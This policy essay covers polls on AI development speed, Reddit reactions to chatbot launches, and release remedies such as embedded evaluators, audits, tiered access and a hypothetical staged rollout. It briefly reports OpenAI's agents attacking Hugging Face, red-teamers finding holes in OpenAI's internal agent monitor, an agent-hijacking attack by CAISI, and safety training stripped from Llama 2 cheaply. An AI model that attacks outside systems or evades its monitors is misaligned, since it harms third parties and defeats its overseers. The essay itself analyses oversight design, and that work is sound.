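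| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Slower | As now | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Reported October 8, 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Reported around October 1, 2026 | Americans | Should development of powerful AI pause, slow down, continue as now or speed up? | 77% (30% pause, 47% slow down) | 14% | 5% |
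| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended September 20, 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good | Not offered | 13% bad |
| AIPI/YouGov | July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% | Not reported | 8% |

The results differ partly because the polls worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac mentioned assessing the systems' safety as the reason to pause or slow down, which makes both options more attractive. In the Ipsos poll, about a third of people were unsure or didn't answer. The change in wording also means these figures can't be used to identify a trend since 2023.

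None of the four questions was about releasing a chatbot. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might well say AI is moving too fast, but another month of safety tests before a launch wouldn't protect his job. About eight in ten people in that poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

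Most people still choose safety when pollsters mention foreign competition. In the Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the reverse. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters in February. Still, 69% told Quinnipiac that competing with China was important. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

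### Do people want tests, limits and open models?

Support for testing before launch is even broader. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) on June 18 and 19, while Fable 5 was offline. Of those adults, 89% said the most powerful systems should be "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 81% would let the federal government block a release "if it is found to pose a risk".

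These numbers probably overstate how firm people's views are. Verasight only let people support or oppose each measure. It also asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge if "the model" was safe. That question let them answer that they weren't familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did. Almost any model poses some risk, so the 81% also doesn't show how much risk people would accept.

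Two other surveys suggest that the support isn't just an effect of Verasight's wording. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, 48% wanted the government to run them, and 37% wanted each company to. It gives no survey dates or sample size. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals to regulate AI.

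The disputes of 2026 seem to have changed few minds about regulation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19 said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The share was the same in the spring, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the government suspended Fable 5.

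The public may be stricter than the labs about what chatbots should refuse. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 adult citizens from April 1 to 5 what publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do, showing each person ten of 15 items. While 76% opposed letting the tools give weapons instructions, 54% also opposed letting them provide medical information without a diagnosis or treatment plan, and only 27% would allow it.

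Yet 30% of respondents to another question in the survey had used AI for health advice, and 42% said they wouldn't consider it. People who would never ask a chatbot about their health lose nothing if it refuses to answer, so a limit can have majority support and still be unfair to the people who need the answers.

No good poll seems to exist on whether labs should publish their models' weights. One would be hard to write, since only 31% of Verasight's respondents had heard of DeepSeek. The nearest substitute is AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). Two-thirds of 1,023 likely voters ranked keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries above accelerating innovation, and 21% preferred innovation. The poll, fielded on June 18, was about chip exports, so it is at most indirect evidence of opposition to open weights. A voter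 could put security first and still want hospitals to have a model they can run themselves.

### Whom do people trust?

Anthropic paid for the largest of these surveys. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

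Because people have little trust in either companies or government, their answers about who should have the final say over AI depend heavily on the dispute they have in mind. In Verasight's June survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say over AI companies in disputes about safety, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. But in a poll published under the name of ITIF, a technology think tank, 67% said that companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products "even if the government disagrees". That poll took place on February 25, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and also asked about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

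The two results are compatible. A person can want officials to stop a company from selling a dangerous model and also want the company to refuse to help officials spy on citizens.

None of these pollsters put the same questions to AI experts, so the results can't show whether specialists and the public want different things.

### What launch-day posts can measure

Online reactions to a launch look very different from the polls. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts from 20 forums about chatbots, dated between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to find posts that named a chatbot and to label each attitude as positive, neutral or negative. In a check of 150 posts, the labels matched those of human readers fairly well. The researchers compared equal periods before and after each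 release.

| Release | Change in share of positive posts | Change in share of negative posts | What users discussed more afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points | Programming with Claude Code |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points | The loss of GPT-4o and worse performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 points | +8.0 points | Unmet expectations, reliability and Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points | Errors, downtime and censorship |

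DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception, largely because so many people wanted to use it and couldn't. The researchers had only 119 suitable posts from before that release and 2,253 from after it, so the size of the change is uncertain. The complaints that grew most around these launches were about access, reliability and lost features, not inadequate safety testing.

Other studies of the GPT-5 launch found similar complaints. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), 27.2% of posts on ChatGPT's main forum in that period expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai coded 1,482 posts from the campaign to restore GPT-4o and found that about 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks.

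*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a larger collection of about 57,000 posts. The most common theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, followed by experiences with GPT-4o itself at 14.9%. Many of these users objected to how OpenAI had treated them as well as to losing the model.

Posts are a poor sample of opinion because people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users hate an update and the rest are content. If 10% of the unhappy users and 0.2% of the contented ones each write one post, there will be 500 hostile posts and 190 friendly ones. About 72% of the posts are then hostile, although 95% of users are content.

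Some people also post many times, and AI may have written some posts. People who don't use chatbots are mostly missing from forums about them, and 24% of Verasight's respondents said they never used AI tools. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that Reddit users are likely to be more technical than the public and quicker to adopt new products.

Pollsters can get people's own words without these problems. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud between March 23 and April 3. Many saw AI's potential, but concern was widespread. Posts are still better for finding faults, because a company can start looking for a bug after one accurate report of a lost conversation.

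### Why critics disagree

People may simply object to whatever raises the risk of the harm they fear most. Verasight's results by age fit this fairly well. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% were very concerned about AI that humans can't control or shut down, compared with 34% of those under 30. The older group was also more likely to strongly support outside review before deployment, by 60% to 45%. But 59% of the younger group felt at least some anxiety about employment, compared with 39% of the older group. These are group averages, so they don't show that the same individuals held both views.

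Dario Amodei and the companies behind the open-weights letter all worry about cyberattacks, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence could eventually settle that question.

The remedies people choose depend partly on whom they trust. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to slow dangerous AI, but he didn't welcome the government's limits on GPT-5.6 because he didn't trust the White House to approve customers case by case. The 28 groups that asked to see the secret review framework also wanted oversight that outsiders could check.

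The third explanation is money and convenience, which predicts companies' positions better than individuals'. About 6% of respondents to Anthropic's survey used AI daily both at work and at home. They were much less likely than others to want AI slowed or stopped, as one would expect of people who benefit from it. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience found chatbots' biology refusals frustrating but still thought they were right.

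Some companies also take positions that seem to go against their own interests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune on July 23 that he didn't support a ban on Chinese open models, which compete with OpenAI's (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). A cynic could reply that OpenAI wanted to please developers. But one can nearly always find some interest behind a position afterwards, so this explanation is hard to disprove and therefore less informative than it looks.

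Some people who doubt the labs' claims still think the risks justify restrictions or other precautions. In 2019 Jeremy Howard saw no great technical advance in GPT-2 but thought delaying the full model was worthwhile. The security professionals who asked the government to restore Fable 5 doubted that Mythos models were unique, yet they counted Fable 5's safeguards in its favour. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal reject much of the talk about AI causing human extinction and see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. They still want developers and governments to address the risk that people will misuse such tools.

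### An interested party can still be right

The Breakthrough writers complain that arguments about companies' motives have overshadowed the study of the risk itself. A company's stake in a claim is a good reason to discount its word, but it doesn't make the claim false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its developer announces that it is. The reader believes the company would say so 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the publicity is useful. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%. If the announcement came instead from an independent tester who would also report a real danger 90% of the time but raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, it would rise to about 79%. Even if the company would make the announcement 90% of the time either way,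 the probability should stay at 30%, so the profit motive alone is no reason to lower it.

A company's self-interest is a much stronger reason to discount a claim that rests on its word, such as Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, than one outsiders can check, such as Anthropic's argument that users can strip the safeguards from open models. An interested company may also tell the truth selectively, so readers should look for any comparisons or failed tests it left out.

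Ignoring everyone with a stake would also mean ignoring most of the people who know the systems well. The Breakthrough writers have no obvious product to sell, but they say they have no special knowledge of AI.

The public seems able to distrust a company and still support what it proposes. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Yet large majorities of them supported independent testing, disclosure of test results and a government power to block releases, all of which Anthropic has proposed. Verasight didn't tell respondents about Anthropic's proposals, and some might have answered differently if it had.

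## Can one release policy answer opposite objections?

A lab that followed the polls would publish its test results and let outsiders examine each model before launch. It could do both and still keep the weights from criminals. Other conflicts also disappear when a lab decides each question separately. It can give a few researchers far deeper access than the public gets. It can also tell users whenever a filter weakens an answer and still block just as much.

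Some conflicts remain whatever release policy a lab chooses. Anyone free to alter a model can also remove its safeguards. Defenders can't have a head start if everyone gets the model on the same day. A user can't prove that she works for a hospital and stay anonymous. If a lab can cut off a criminal, it can also cut off a foreign company whose government is in a dispute with Washington. Any policy will disappoint somebody in each of these cases. The main remedies mostly change who decides, what evidence they see, and how long the disappointed people have to wait.

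### Boards that choose the first users

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (May 2022), Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues proposed that an independent board should choose who gets a new model early. This would make it harder for a lab to favour good customers or punish critics.

Labs have so far kept the choice of who gets a model first or shared it with the government. In 2023, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve either company's launch of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board is a weaker precedent because it ruled on launches, not on who should get a model first, and both companies stood to earn money from a launch.

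An independent board could plausibly pick a model's first 50 users and hear appeals from people the lab later rejects. But it would struggle to vet the hundreds of thousands of organisations and people that Anthropic estimates need advanced cyber tools. It also wouldn't satisfy those it left out, or critics who think nobody should have the model yet.

### Protection for uninvited testers

People who test a chatbot without asking its developer risk a ban or a lawsuit if they break the terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish them if they act in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October wanted more such protection for AI testers. People who report software security flaws already had legal protections and paid rewards. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane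 Intelligence, which helped organise the workshop, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

An early version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* shows how a safe harbour works. OpenAI treats good-faith security research as authorised under American computer-crime law, promises not to sue over accidental violations, and waives the terms of service that would forbid the work. In return, researchers must report a flaw promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details secret until OpenAI lets them publish, which it aims to do within 90 days.

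Secrecy makes sense for a bug that criminals could use before OpenAI fixes it, but much less for a finding that a chatbot encourages suicidal users, which the public needs to know at once. It also isn't clear that a policy about security vulnerabilities would protect whoever reported the chatbot's behavior. A law could cover both kinds of research and stop the company from deciding when the public hears about its own faults.

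A safe harbour gives testers no more access than other customers, so they still can't examine internal models. It also doesn't protect employees who talk to testers. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

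### Evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before any launch, so testing a finished product couldn't have caught the problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, uses this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) to argue that outside evaluators should work inside the labs. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

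In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way around the dispute over secrecy. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some would help attackers or competitors. Instead, the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR began working inside Anthropic in October. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour)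 and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models).

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe much narrower arrangements than METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
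| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and any further access |
| Publication | No veto on findings, but narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

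Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public won't read the part about internal models, which outsiders know least about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. After the dismissals, a worried employee might well keep quiet.

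OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support both judgments.

The limited access has already helped outsiders find flaws that nobody could have found by testing the public chatbot. Over three weeks, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

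But there are few evaluators, and they have little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site. The team had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it considered much less reliable than human researchers.

Some evaluators also have business ties to the labs. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

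Embedded evaluators can make a lab less secretive, but they don't help a biologist whose questions the lab blocks. They may also be unable to stop a hasty launch, since their agreements mainly cover what they can see and publish.

### Compulsory audits

A lab that invites evaluators can decline to invite them back after a critical report. Illinois's SB 315 takes the alternative approach of compulsory audits. A legal duty could also force a lab to show an auditor evidence it would rather withhold.

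Voluntary reviews give some idea of what an auditor could add. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the main claims in part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how its models were used inside the company. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it didn't review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. Such a review is informative for readers who trust METR, but it doesn't let critics check the evidence themselves.

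Someone also has to pay the auditors. If each lab hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting the lab. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every lab and assign the auditors itself.

The result of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. If a lab is audited against its own safety policy, it could pass by following a weak one. Most audit proposals are about danger, but a law could also require auditors to measure how often a lab's filters block legitimate security or medical work. This would give independent evidence to people who find chatbots too restrictive, though labs might not loosen their filters in response.

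### Delayed weights and regulated tiers

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first give defenders time to use the model. Z.ai did this for two weeks with GLM-5.3. A fixed delay is easy to announce but may end before anyone has repaired much. The developer could instead wait for a certain number of repairs, but then people who need the weights would have no date to plan around. A delay also doesn't change the fact that the developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them.

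Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who gets which models. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, has registration and other controls that tighten as models become more capable. Tier 3 contains frontier models, whose weights would stay private. Only vetted organisations could use them, and their activity would be logged.

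The public body would rate each model from 1 to 3 on four things: its capability (*C*), how independently it acts (*A*), how serious the consequences are in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A moderately capable model that can act alone for long periods could therefore end up in Tier 3. Toh and Jain also express the breadth of access as a number, *X*, from 0 for no access to 1 for unrestricted, anonymous download. *X* must not exceed a limit, *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*). The limit falls or stays the same as *C*, *A* or *D* rises, and rises or stays the same as the safety record improves.

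The proposal is untested, and it gives no values for *B*, so two regulators could follow it and make opposite decisions about the same model. Its use of intended purpose also creates a loophole. A developer that offers a weak model for running a power grid would have to put it in Tier 3, but an electricity company could download a similar model another developer offers for teaching and use it to run the grid.

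Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and they hope that a broad Tier 2 and access for vetted researchers would limit this. Companies that want the best model on their own machines, out of reach of any government, would still object.

### One model's first year

Suppose a lab has trained a model, Heron, that finds and exploits software flaws better than any model on sale. A policy that combined these remedies might take a year.

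For the first two months, only the lab's staff use Heron. Before they start, the lab has to show that Heron keeps to its permissions in an isolated system and that its monitors catch people who try to evade them. Outsiders make those attempts, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. A safety officer who doesn't report to the product team decides whether internal use can begin, and embedded evaluators can take objections to the board or a regulator. Some safety advocates would say the lab shouldn't have trained Heron, while other AI researchers would complain that the lab has kept the best tool for itself.

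In months three and four, outside testers compare Heron with its rivals on equal terms, then try it against defended networks. The lab publishes the results without the working exploits.

Testers need enough time to reconsider their first conclusions. In 2025, the US government's CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

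A public body sets Heron's pass mark before anyone sees the results. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) argues that deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a moral judgement, which neither a developer's safety engineers nor its managers should make alone. Uninvited academics would still complain that they couldn't repeat the tests, and the lab's investors would complain about the delay.

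Verified defenders get Heron from month five to month eight. Applicants must prove their identity and their permission to test the systems they name. An independent board picks the first group, the lab admits later applicants under published rules, and the board hears appeals. The lab may move to the next stage once defenders have repaired, say, nine in ten of the critical flaws they have confirmed. Firms in excluded countries would call this unfair, and volunteer maintainers would object to the volume of reports unless the lab paid for help.

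In month nine the lab opens a hosted version to a small share of the public, then gradually to everyone. It must first publish how many attacks its filters miss and how often they block legitimate security work. An outside tester confirms the figures. The lab can decide on this release itself because it can withdraw the model within an hour. Security testers without formal credentials would still find the filters too strict, and safety advocates would expect someone to get past them.

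The decision on whether to release the weights comes at the end of the year. The public body should make it, because nobody can reverse a release and the consequences fall mostly on people outside the lab. It should assume that users will remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing power. Testers therefore need to remove Heron's refusals themselves and compare the resulting model with the best one people can already download.

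No test result would satisfy both safety advocates and a foreign electricity company. If Heron is far stronger and many important systems are still unpatched, the body should refuse and look again in six months, but the company would then still depend on the lab and its government. If the body approves, safety advocates will object that it can't undo a mistake.

### When a rival releases an equal model

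This plan assumes that the lab controls when skills like Heron's become widely available. In AISI's tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so people might be able to download an equally capable model before the public could use Heron through a website.

Suppose Heron finds 1,000 serious flaws, defenders repair 100 a month, and a rival publishes an equal model at the end of month six. Defenders who got Heron at the start of month five will have repaired 200 flaws by then, leaving 800 that attackers could find with the rival's model. If the lab had let a few trusted maintainers start at the beginning of month three, during the outside tests, 600 would remain. If it had also paid for enough help to double the repair rate, 200 would remain. The example assumes that the two models find the same flaws and that users install the repairs.

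Repairing a system protects its users from both Heron and the rival's model, while restricting Heron for another year would leave unrepaired systems exposed to the rival's. A lab that expects a rival to catch up should therefore spend heavily on repairs early, even though admitting maintainers before the tests are finished would draw complaints that the lab was too hasty.

The lab should also state in advance which rules a rival's release would change. It could loosen its filters for tasks the rival's model does equally well, because blocking them would no longer prevent much harm. An outside tester should confirm that the models are equal on those tasks, since a lab that wants to sell Heron has a reason to exaggerate its competitor's abilities. The lab should keep its controls on internal use, because the rival's release doesn't make Heron's agents less likely to break into another company.

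A law that bound every lab in a country would stop domestic rivals from undercutting a careful lab, but not foreign ones. Toh and Jain accept that some developers in other countries will publish frontier weights anyway, and claim only that regulated tiers would make this rarer and more expensive. Even that could help if defenders gained a few more months and used them to make repairs.
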